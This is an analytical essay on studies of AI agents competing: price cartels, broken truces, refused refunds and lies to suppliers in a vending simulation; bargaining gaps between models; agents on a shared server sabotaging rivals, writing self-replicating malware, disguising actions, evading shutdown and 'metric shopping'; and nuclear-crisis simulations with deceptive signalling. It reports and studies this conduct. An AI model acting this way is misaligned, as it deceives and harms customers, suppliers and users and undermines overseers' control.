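Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played six games in July. They knew their rivals were AI agents but not which models they were, because the agents had human names. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games. Even after recognizing at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, it moved towards deals to set minimum prices or split up the products.

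GPT-5.6 Sol, the eventual winner, also cheated by suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Over the whole round, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

By these counts, Opus 5 broke the most agreements, but it was not necessarily the least reliable partner. A model that makes twenty truces and breaks eleven keeps a larger share of its promises than one that makes two and breaks both. Some breaches may also have been accidental, because a model can break an agreement that is no longer in its context.

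Both TechRepublic and Vending Times gave Opus 5's average balance in this competition as $11,182. That figure is its average over five runs of the single-player test, where it had no rivals. The mistake makes the model that broke the most truces look like the winner, when it came second in the Arena with about $7,000.

It did not lose by much, though. For the single-player test, Andon Labs gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average as $9,619 ± $1,338 and Opus 5's as $11,182 ± $2,094. Suppose that the ± figures are standard deviations of individual runs and that Arena games vary by similar amounts. The standard error of the difference between two six-game averages is then

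√[(1,338² + 2,094²) / 6] ≈ $1,014

If the ± figures are already standard errors, the uncertainty is even larger. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of about $400 could easily be luck, so the round doesn't show which of the two is the better competitor. Kimi K3 was so far behind that its result is much less likely to be luck.

Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

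Refusing refunds did save Opus 5 money, but not much. If both totals cover the same six games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a game in refunds and Opus 5 about $1. The $108 difference is roughly 1.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance. If Opus 5 had paid refunds at the same rate, it would have finished about $500 behind instead of $400.

### Why the truces were fragile

A simplified example shows how tempting it is to break a price truce. Suppose three machines sell the same can, which costs each seller $1. Every day, 90 customers buy from the cheapest machine if it charges $2 or less.

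If all three charge $2, each sells 30 cans and earns $30 a day. If one charges $1.99, it sells all 90 and earns $89.10. The others will eventually notice. If they then cut their prices to cost and keep them there, nobody earns anything for the rest of the year.

Because the Arena counts only the final balance, a dollar earned in the first month is worth the same as one earned in the last. With D days left, keeping the truce earns 30D. If the others take k days to respond, breaking it earns 89.10k. Breaking the truce therefore pays only when

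D < 89.10k / 30 ≈ 3k

Undercutting is profitable only in the last two days of the year if rivals respond after one day, or in the last 20 days if they take a week. A seller that expects a permanent price war should therefore keep the truce for most of the year, yet Opus 5 broke nearly two truces per game.

One possible explanation is that its rivals forgave it. If a price war lasts only one day before everyone returns to $2, the undercutter gains $59.10 on the first day and loses $30 on the second, so breaking the truce is profitable at almost any time. Opus 5 may also have misjudged the consequences, since its record contains no calculation like this one. The incentive to undercut is probably weaker in practice than in the example, because a vending machine holds a limited number of cans and may run out before serving everyone.

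Messages do little to solve the problem. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender. A seller that plans to keep its price at $2 wants its rivals to do the same, and so does a seller that plans to undercut them at $1.99. Both have reason to promise a high price, so rivals learn little from the promise about which kind of seller they are dealing with. Messages can still settle which price everyone should aim for, which the silent sellers in the earlier experiments had to discover by trial and error.

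An agreement to split up the products can be easier to keep. Suppose two machines each have room for only one kind of product. A machine earns $60 a day if it alone sells drinks and $40 if it alone sells snacks. If both sell the same thing, a price war reduces their profits to zero.

| | B sells drinks | B sells snacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells drinks** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A sells snacks** | 40, 60 | 0, 0 |

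If A announces that it will sell drinks and B believes it, B's best response is to sell snacks. The announcement works because A then has no reason to go back on its word. The first to claim drinks can also gain an advantage, earning $20 a day more for as long as the arrangement lasts.

Opus 4.8 took part in deals to divide the market, and Opus 5 proposed splitting products. If their machines had room for both drinks and snacks, each seller would again be tempted to add the other's product at a slightly lower price. It would be useful to know whether these deals outlasted the price truces.

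### September: no cartels, but plenty of lies

None of the models colluded in September. Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and rejected it each time. The three sellers still ended with a combined $26,554, about 50% more than the roughly $17,600 in July. Better models could account for much of that increase, but it suggests that the July cartels did not make the sellers especially rich, perhaps because they kept collapsing before they could raise prices for long.

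In September, the models lied mostly to suppliers. Because models sometimes misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view as it wrote, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This strict standard makes the examples fairly convincing evidence of deliberate deception.

In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were roughly what its previous distributor had charged. For example, it gave the price of a can of Coca-Cola as $0.95, when it had paid about $1.20. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, though it had done so for only about three weeks.

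In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It asked its supplier for $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers. It refused most refunds, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments so it could keep goods a supplier had sent twice by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs had not previously seen a GPT model lie to suppliers.

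### Does misconduct win?

The results offer little evidence that a model has to cheat to win. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who asked. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. In the single-player test, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

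Fable 5 started all the cartels in its round and came last, which can happen because a cartel also benefits sellers that stay out of it. In the example with three machines, if two agree to charge $2 and the third refuses to join, the third can charge $1.99 and sell to everyone. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation in June, and may have earned more because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were keeping their prices up.

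Opus 4.8, however, was more honest than Opus 4.7 and did worse, both alone and in the Arena. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing quotes may have helped it do so. But Opus 4.8 also lost about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine mostly empty, and refused to lower the price of a Coke that had stopped selling. These mistakes could explain its poor results even if its honesty had no effect.

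Opus 5.5, which gave up cartels, made $9,235 in the single-player test, less than the $11,182 Opus 5 made. That test has no rivals to form a cartel with, so giving up cartels cannot explain the difference.

Some kinds of misconduct also pay more than others. Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a can with the invented soda price. On 1,000 cans that comes to $350, more than three times what Opus 5 saved in an average game by refusing refunds. Lying to suppliers probably pays in this simulation, at least when the supplier can't check what a competitor charges. Refusing refunds pays a little. Whether breaking a truce pays depends on how rivals respond, which is harder to predict.

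Comparing different models cannot separate these effects from ordinary business skill. A better test would run the same model against the same rivals in two sets of games, and in one set its prompt would forbid false statements and price agreements. The difference in its final balance would show how much the misconduct was worth, provided the model obeyed the prompt and there were enough games to average out luck.

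## Negotiations between stronger and weaker models

The suppliers in the vending simulation had no owners who lost money when a model bargained their prices down. But when people on both sides of a deal use AI agents, a better price for one owner is a worse price for the other. If the more capable model reliably gets the better price, its owner's gains add up over repeated deals, and the other owner may never find out that they are getting worse prices.

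### How a small bias adds up

If an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, any price in between benefits both. The difference of 20 is the bargaining surplus, and the price determines how they divide it. At a price of 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5, while at 50 each gains 10.

Now suppose the buyer's agent is only slightly weaker, and pays 50.50 on average instead of 50. If individual prices vary with a standard deviation of 4, nobody could see this bias in a single deal. Over 1,000 deals, it costs the buyer

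1,000 × 0.50 = 500

or 5% of the 10,000 it would have gained from even splits. Random variation in the total is only about 4 × √1,000 ≈ 126, because lucky and unlucky deals largely cancel out. If the average price were 55, the buyer would lose 5,000. Its owner might still be satisfied, since buyers usually don't know the seller's cost and every price below 60 looks like a gain.

### Three bargaining games

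Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, used this same sale, with a cost of 40 and a value of 60, to compare six models available in late 2025. These were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each role, every model played 20 games against each of the six, including itself.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents both as seller and as buyer. Claude was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini earned the least. GPT-4.1 mini bargained much worse than GPT-4.1 despite similar scores on general benchmarks, so an owner could not have relied on those scores to choose an agent.

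The models also played two other games:

- The multi-turn ultimatum game differs from the ordinary one in that the players can exchange several offers before the game ends.
- In the resource exchange game, each player starts with a stock of items and they negotiate a trade. A player's payoff is the change in its total number of items.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in both. As the proposer in the ultimatum game, it kept 83.35 units on average against GPT-4.1 mini. Part of this could be due to the role, but Gemini also earned noticeably more as proposer than other models did.

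In the exchange game, one player's gain in items is always the other's loss, and either player can avoid a loss by refusing to trade. Any model that ended with fewer items had therefore agreed to the trade. This may not always have been a mistake, since the instructions only told models to maximize their total resources, and some may have accepted fewer items in return for a more balanced mix.

### The pull of the opening offer

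The seller always made the first offer in the buyer–seller game. To see how much that offer mattered, Ríos and colleagues ran 100 games in which two copies of the same model bargained, with the seller's cost drawn at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. They expressed each price as a fraction of the distance from cost to value. The rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that a higher opening offer always went with a higher final price.

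They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. The correlation probably exaggerates the effect, because opening offers often landed on 50 or another multiple of five, whatever the seller's cost was. Suppose every game opened at 50 and closed at 48. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the opening offer and final price are 0.75 and 0.70 of the way from cost to value. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, those fractions are 0.25 and 0.20. The fractions rise and fall together even though the opening offer never changed. A better test would be to make the seller open higher in some games and check whether the final price was also higher.

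The round numbers are themselves a problem. A seller with a cost of 40 that opens at 50 can earn at most 10 in profit, even if the buyer would have paid 80.

Better reasoning did not remove these habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest bargainer and also had the higher correlation. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that agents often worked out early what the other side wanted, but that opening offers and small concessions shaped the negotiation more than any plan based on that knowledge.

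### What a weaker agent costs its owner

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied bargaining that was closer to ordinary shopping. Nine models negotiated over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the cost of a weak agent, the researchers compared the 39 cases that every pairing had completed, using two DeepSeek-R1 agents as the baseline.

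| Weaker model | Price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% higher | 14.1% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% higher | 7.6% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% higher | 6.9% lower |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as lost seller profit, but they calculated it from the prices paid, and the loss of profit is much larger. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents settled about 6% below the retail price, while GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1 at about 17% below. If a product retails for $100 and costs the seller $80, the seller's profit falls from about $14 to less than $3. The table's percentages also depend heavily on the homes, since the average payment was about $1.4 million.

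OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator on price but completed relatively few sales. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5.

An owner would easily notice some failures, such as Qwen2.5-7B exceeding its budget in about 12% of cases. But an owner who checks only that the agent stayed within budget would miss the 2% overpayment. They would also miss that buyers' agents bargained less when they had more money to spend, and that some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller their budget.

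### When the fastest seller wins

A buyer can avoid a seller's high opening price by asking other sellers. Customers' agents did little of this in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft where they could search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. They chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and under some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did.

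Bansal and colleagues report that having the first proposal gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

Taking the first offer does no harm when several are equally good, but the customer loses out when a better one is on its way. This habit may help explain why a wider choice made customers worse off. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. It fell by 44% with GPT-5, though that model was running with minimal reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early proposals were more likely to be poor when agents had contacted more unsuitable businesses, but they did not test this separately.

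The business that responds fastest has the advantage here, even if its model is not the most capable. A slower business loses orders even when its prices are lower, and it never learns that it responded too late.

### Real goods in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the question with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on the company's Slack without checking with anyone. In the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

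Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. This random assignment makes the study fairly convincing, because the same people were trying to trade the same things with different agents.

Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median item sold for $12. Someone who made five or six deals would be about $14 worse off with Haiku. Haiku users also completed about two fewer deals each. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

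People did not seem to notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But if the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would have cancelled out in this average.

The rankings are more informative. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which means many owners might be able to tell the difference. But the participants could compare four sets of results side by side, while an ordinary owner sees only one.

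### Does the more capable model always win?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew the likely demand for the product. The table, calculated from their results, shows the first model's share of the surplus.

| Pairing | As seller | As buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 65% | 52% | 59% |
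| Gemini 3 Pro against GPT-5.2 | 57% | 54% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Qwen3-Max | 39% | 79% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 41% | 66% | 54% |

GPT-5.2 got the larger share against the smaller model in its family, both as a buyer and as a seller, partly because it held out longer when selling. Gemini 3 Pro had the advantage overall against the best models from both other companies, but it got the smaller share when selling to Qwen3-Max.

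Liang and Xu conclude that the benefit of greater capability "does not survive across providers". Their experiment cannot establish this, because its pairings across companies used only flagship models. It shows that three top models can differ considerably as bargainers, but a top model from one company might still beat a small model from another.

An agent's prompt could matter more than its model. Each prompt gave both sides' discount factors, which set how much they lost by waiting. In the matches between flagships, the buyer took 81% of the surplus when the seller was less patient and 46% when the buyer was. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because that instruction mostly changes how an agent talks, while a discount factor changes what it should accept. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made negotiations shorter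 but left the split about the same.

### The same partner or a new one

A weaker agent has more options if it will meet the same partner again. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 always insists on 55, and the buyer values the item at 60. In a single deal, the buyer should accept because it gains 5. With 1,000 deals ahead, it could refuse the first 100 to try to force the price down to 50. If that works, it gains 900 × 10 = 9,000, compared with 5,000 for always accepting 55. Each refusal also costs the seller 15. If the seller never changes its demand, refusing is pointless, as it is against a fixed extortion strategy. With a new partner every time, the buyer loses 5 with each refusal, and any benefit goes to other buyers.

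Repetition could also help the stronger agent, which might learn the other side's limits and use them in every later deal. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests this ability by having an agent buy from the same suppliers for a simulated year. Each supplier's lowest acceptable price for a product stays the same, but the agent has to keep its own record of past deals. The agent's score depends partly on how quickly the price of a regularly ordered product falls towards that minimum.

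In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same group of agents negotiates a series of agreements and settles each by vote, so trust from one negotiation can affect the next.

| Study | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Ríos and colleagues | One-off: 20 separate games per pairing and role |
| Zhu and colleagues | One-off: a separate negotiation for each product and budget |
| Bansal and colleagues | One-off: many traders, with no learning from past deals |
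| Anthropic | Many one-off deals among 69 people's agents |
| Liang and Xu | One-off: separate supply contracts |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | Repeated: the same suppliers for a year |
| *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* | Repeated: the same group in a series of games |

In Project Deal, two agents could meet again over another item, but Anthropic did not analyze such cases separately. The five studies that measured what a weaker or slower agent loses therefore provide little evidence about regular partners. They show that a stronger model can take a steady share across many separate deals, but the weaker side had no real opportunity to adapt, so the studies do not show a lasting advantage in the stricter sense used here.

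### Switching to a better model

The most obvious way for an owner who loses 0.50 a deal to adapt is to switch to the stronger model when it becomes available, so the rival's advantage may last only until the next release. The changing winners in Vending-Bench Arena support this, and Liang and Xu expect some of their own results to change as companies update their models. If a better model arrives after 250 deals, the buyer in the first example has lost 125 instead of 500.

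This requires the owner to notice the loss. An owner who doesn't know the seller's cost could give half the deals to each of two models and compare the prices. With a standard deviation of 4, a difference of 0.50 equals two standard errors only when

4 × √(2/n) = 0.25, so n = 512

for each model, or about 1,000 deals altogether. A large company might complete that many in a day, but a household might never do so. Negotiating in person may not help much either, since Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students.

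The stronger side can upgrade too. If one owner always pays for the newest model and the other always uses a cheap one, the gap can persist through many releases even though no single model stays ahead for long. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that agents could increase the advantages of people who already have more resources, but that widely available capable agents could reduce disadvantages by doing work that used to require expensive experts.

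Giving buyers and sellers the same model would still not guarantee them equal shares of the surplus. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. With GPT-5.2 on both sides, the buyer took 38%. A firm that mostly sells would get little of the surplus if everyone switched to Qwen3-Max.

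## Escalation in a shared codebase and in simulated nuclear crises

A seller that loses a customer can try again with the next one, but agents that share a computer can sometimes end the competition by locking their rivals out. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on such a conflict alongside its pricing game.

### Three agents and one server

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held the Python code for an application's backend, the part that works behind the scenes. Anthropic told each copy to migrate the backend to a different programming language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model. It says that behavior it had seen in real deployments inspired the test.

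The three instructions were incompatible, because an agent that deployed its own version interfered with the other two. The agents were only doing their jobs, but every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals'. They shut down each other's programs, disguised what they were doing, and then wrote self-replicating malware. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars", get stuck in "conflict loops"* (2026) stresses that nobody had told them to attack each other.

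Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access to the server. In others, all but one agent gave up. Anthropic counted a truce only if all three agents agreed to it. The remaining runs never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
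| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force and then a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, in some runs after one agent had used force |

Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026) reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. These percentages fit Anthropic's description but need confirmation, because Hyrax sells software for checking code that agents write and its article credits Anthropic with a figure it had earlier attributed to the UK AI Security Institute.

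Truces became possible when agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left apologies in shared files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. Anthropic attributes the worst behavior, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to those models' repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals.

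Mythos 5 may behave differently with other rivals. All three agents were copies of one model, and copies tend to make similar choices, so an agent ready to offer a truce probably faced two others ready to accept one. A user who shared Anthropic's study on the forum LessWrong was unsure whether the truces had emerged on their own or the model had been deliberately trained to cooperate.

### Why capability and restraint came apart

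The 98% figure describes only how runs ended. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked their rivals out, then undid the lockouts and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

The charger market from the beginning shows why skill at lockouts makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose that each time a player defects, it has a chance q of shutting its rival out permanently, after which it collects 5 in every round. If the first attempt fails, the rival defects forever, and for simplicity nobody tries again. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection when

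R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qT + (1 − q)P] / (1 − δ)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this simplifies to

δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5

When a lockout is impossible, q is 0 and the threshold for δ is 0.5, as before. If a lockout works a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to 0.67. If it works half the time or more, no player is patient enough to cooperate, because the rival is too unlikely to be there to retaliate. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side another reason to strike first.

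A successful lockout is also clearly domination, since the losers cannot recover by changing how they play. It is therefore surprising that some Mythos agents gave up their advantage after winning. Fear of retaliation by the locked-out agents is a poor explanation. The winners may have come to see the conflict as a misunderstanding or expected a human to disapprove, but whatever the reason, it took effect only after the lockout.

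One Mythos Preview agent hesitated beforehand. It described revoking the others' access as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", which suggests it thought they might be people. It weighed this harm against the prospect of an endless conflict that would make the server unusable. That concern is reasonable, but the agent could have stopped and asked someone.

A truce also does not recover the time an agent lost while locked out. On a server that real customers depend on, even a short fight might do more damage than choosing the wrong programming language.

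### The tournament

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and let the winner take over the codebase. The Rust agent expected to do well, and it looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favor Rust. It reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded.

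An agent can have good reason to enter a contest it will probably lose. Suppose that owning the codebase is worth 100 to each agent, and that an endless fight leaves them all with nothing. If Rust has a 70% chance of winning and the others 15% each, the tournament is worth 70 to the Rust agent and 15 to each of its rivals, so all three do better than they would by fighting. It is harder to explain why the losers kept their word, because once they had lost, going back to fighting might have seemed the better way to complete their task.

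The tournament ended the fight, but two agents dropped their users' instructions as a result. A user who asks for a Go backend may want it because the company's engineers know Go, even if Rust is faster. The agents chose speed as the criterion and treated the result as binding, although no user had authorized either decision. At least two of the three instructions had to fail, but the users could have decided which ones, or changed the project so that the backends ran separately.

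In Anthropic's pricing game, agents reached agreements at their customers' expense. The cost of this one fell on the users whose agents lost.

### When agents had nothing to fight over

A similar fight had already broken out by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes Mythos 5 agents that were solving math problems. A faulty setup sometimes started several in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could send requests. Many shut down the agents sharing these resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, in some cases by disguising their programs.

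These agents had no conflicting instructions. Each only had to solve its problems, and they could in principle have shared the resources or taken turns. Some wrongly thought that a safety filter reading their reasoning had shut down their programs. An agent that blames a filter for what its rivals did cannot offer them a truce. This may be why the model that nearly always made peace on the shared server behaved so differently here.

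Anthropic observed this only once, so it is little evidence of how often such fights occur. Still, it weakens the objection that agents fight only when researchers design a conflict for them. That objection applies more strongly to the server experiment, in which Anthropic deliberately gave the agents incompatible goals and enough access to do damage.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five language models they tested in simulated international crises tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. Payne, one of the two researchers who ran the prisoner's dilemma tournaments with an uncertain ending, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and let them build up a history with a single rival.

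Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while State Beta had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model went through the same steps:

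1. It assessed the situation, its own judgment and the rival's credibility.
2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It chose a signal, which was a public statement of what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which did not have to match the signal.

Both states chose at the same time from 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The state that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference was larger. A state won outright once it was five points ahead. If neither got that far ahead, the state with more territory at the end won.

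Because signals were separate from actions, Payne could measure how often the models did what they had announced. GPT-5.2 did so 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases, a pattern that would be useful to a deceiver. Payne reports that Claude's rivals failed to adapt, even though they could see its recent signals and actions side by side.

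Payne calls the signals a way to communicate within a turn, but he also writes that neither side saw the other's signal until the next turn. If the second statement is right, a signal could build a reputation but could not warn the rival within the same turn.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports that in 20 of 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. In 76% of games, a model threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities.

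The 95% may be slightly too high, because Payne counts tactical use from the level of a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of the options above that level are threats. He notes three cases in which a state threatened a strategic attack when nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games and nobody used one later in them, states actually used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

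All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent a technical failure or a misunderstood order. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning before a strategic strike in one of those games and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other. Only the state that had the accident knew it was one, so its rival could not distinguish it from a deliberate attack.

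Opponents moved to a less aggressive action on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. Payne treats this as a failure of deterrence. To support that conclusion fully, he would need to compare this rate with the rate after conventional actions.

### Deadlines and who won

Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Payne calls the other nine open-ended, although the models knew these would stop after 40 turns. The win–loss records below leave out games between copies of the same model, but the nuclear column counts each of them twice, once for each side.

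| Model | Open-ended | With a deadline | Total | Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 | 79% |

Claude finished first with eight wins in 12 games, but an evenly matched player would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Its lead came from beating Gemini in five of six games, as it won only three of six against GPT-5.2.

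GPT-5.2's results changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in only one of its five open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models (the fifth was against a copy of itself). With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. In one competition for mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

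Part of this change could come from GPT-5.2's opponents. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, while five of its eight games with a deadline were against Gemini, the weakest player. But against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that its three wins in those six games would all fall in the deadline games would be 1 in 20.

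The deadline games also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. GPT-5.2 may have escalated because one scenario included a warning that its government was about to be overthrown, rather than because it had only 20 turns. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 in the open-ended games looks lasting, since GPT-5.2 had many turns to respond. At least once, GPT-5.2 correctly noted that Claude might interpret restraint as weakness, but it continued to hold back. GPT-5.2 played differently in the deadline games, so Claude's lead lasted because GPT-5.2 did not adapt, not because GPT-5.2 had no effective response.

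Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human ratings, which tends to reward harmless answers, though he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. Under pressure, GPT-5.2 still ordered nuclear strikes, although in one case it specified that they should hit only military targets and avoid population centers.

### Did the scenarios invite escalation?

No model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to full surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that the models may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

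The prompts gave the models good reason to escalate. In one scenario, allies would abandon a leader who backed down. Another warned that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that success required nuclear action. A third mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons but added that all options must be considered when national survival is at stake.

The scoring also encouraged escalation. A state gained territory only by choosing a more aggressive action than its rival, so if both wanted territory, each had to outdo the other. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the state with more territory still won, and civilian deaths did not count. Threats of a strategic attack gained much less territory before either state had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one first.

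The roles may also explain some of the models' apparent personalities. Payne's briefing described Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and intuitive with bravado. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, which Payne compares to Richard Nixon's "madman" strategy, but when Gemini played Beta it was partly repeating its instructions.

Payne gives two main arguments against the charge of priming. Each model played both states, and its style stayed recognizable whichever one it led. The models also behaved very differently from each other under the same prompts, so the prompts cannot have determined everything. When two copies of Claude played each other, the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

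These are good arguments that the models differ, but they do not explain why all of the models refused to concede anything. Prompts like these would produce that refusal in all of them.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) show how much a prompt's wording can matter. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment, using Mistral-7B, a small open model, to play all eight nations in a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. They ran each version ten times, and more severe actions by a nation raised the score.

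| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| A short summary of research on escalation | About 8% lower |
| A request to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 |
| Much less randomness in the model's output | 3.33 |
| A request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 |

The request to think about de-escalation took up fewer than 50 of the prompt's roughly 1,800 words, and it reduced the number of nuclear actions from about six in all ten runs to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

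That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They tested one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. Every nation also received the same calming request, which does not help a country whose rival uses another prompt. In Payne's open-ended games, only one side held back, and it lost every game against a different model.

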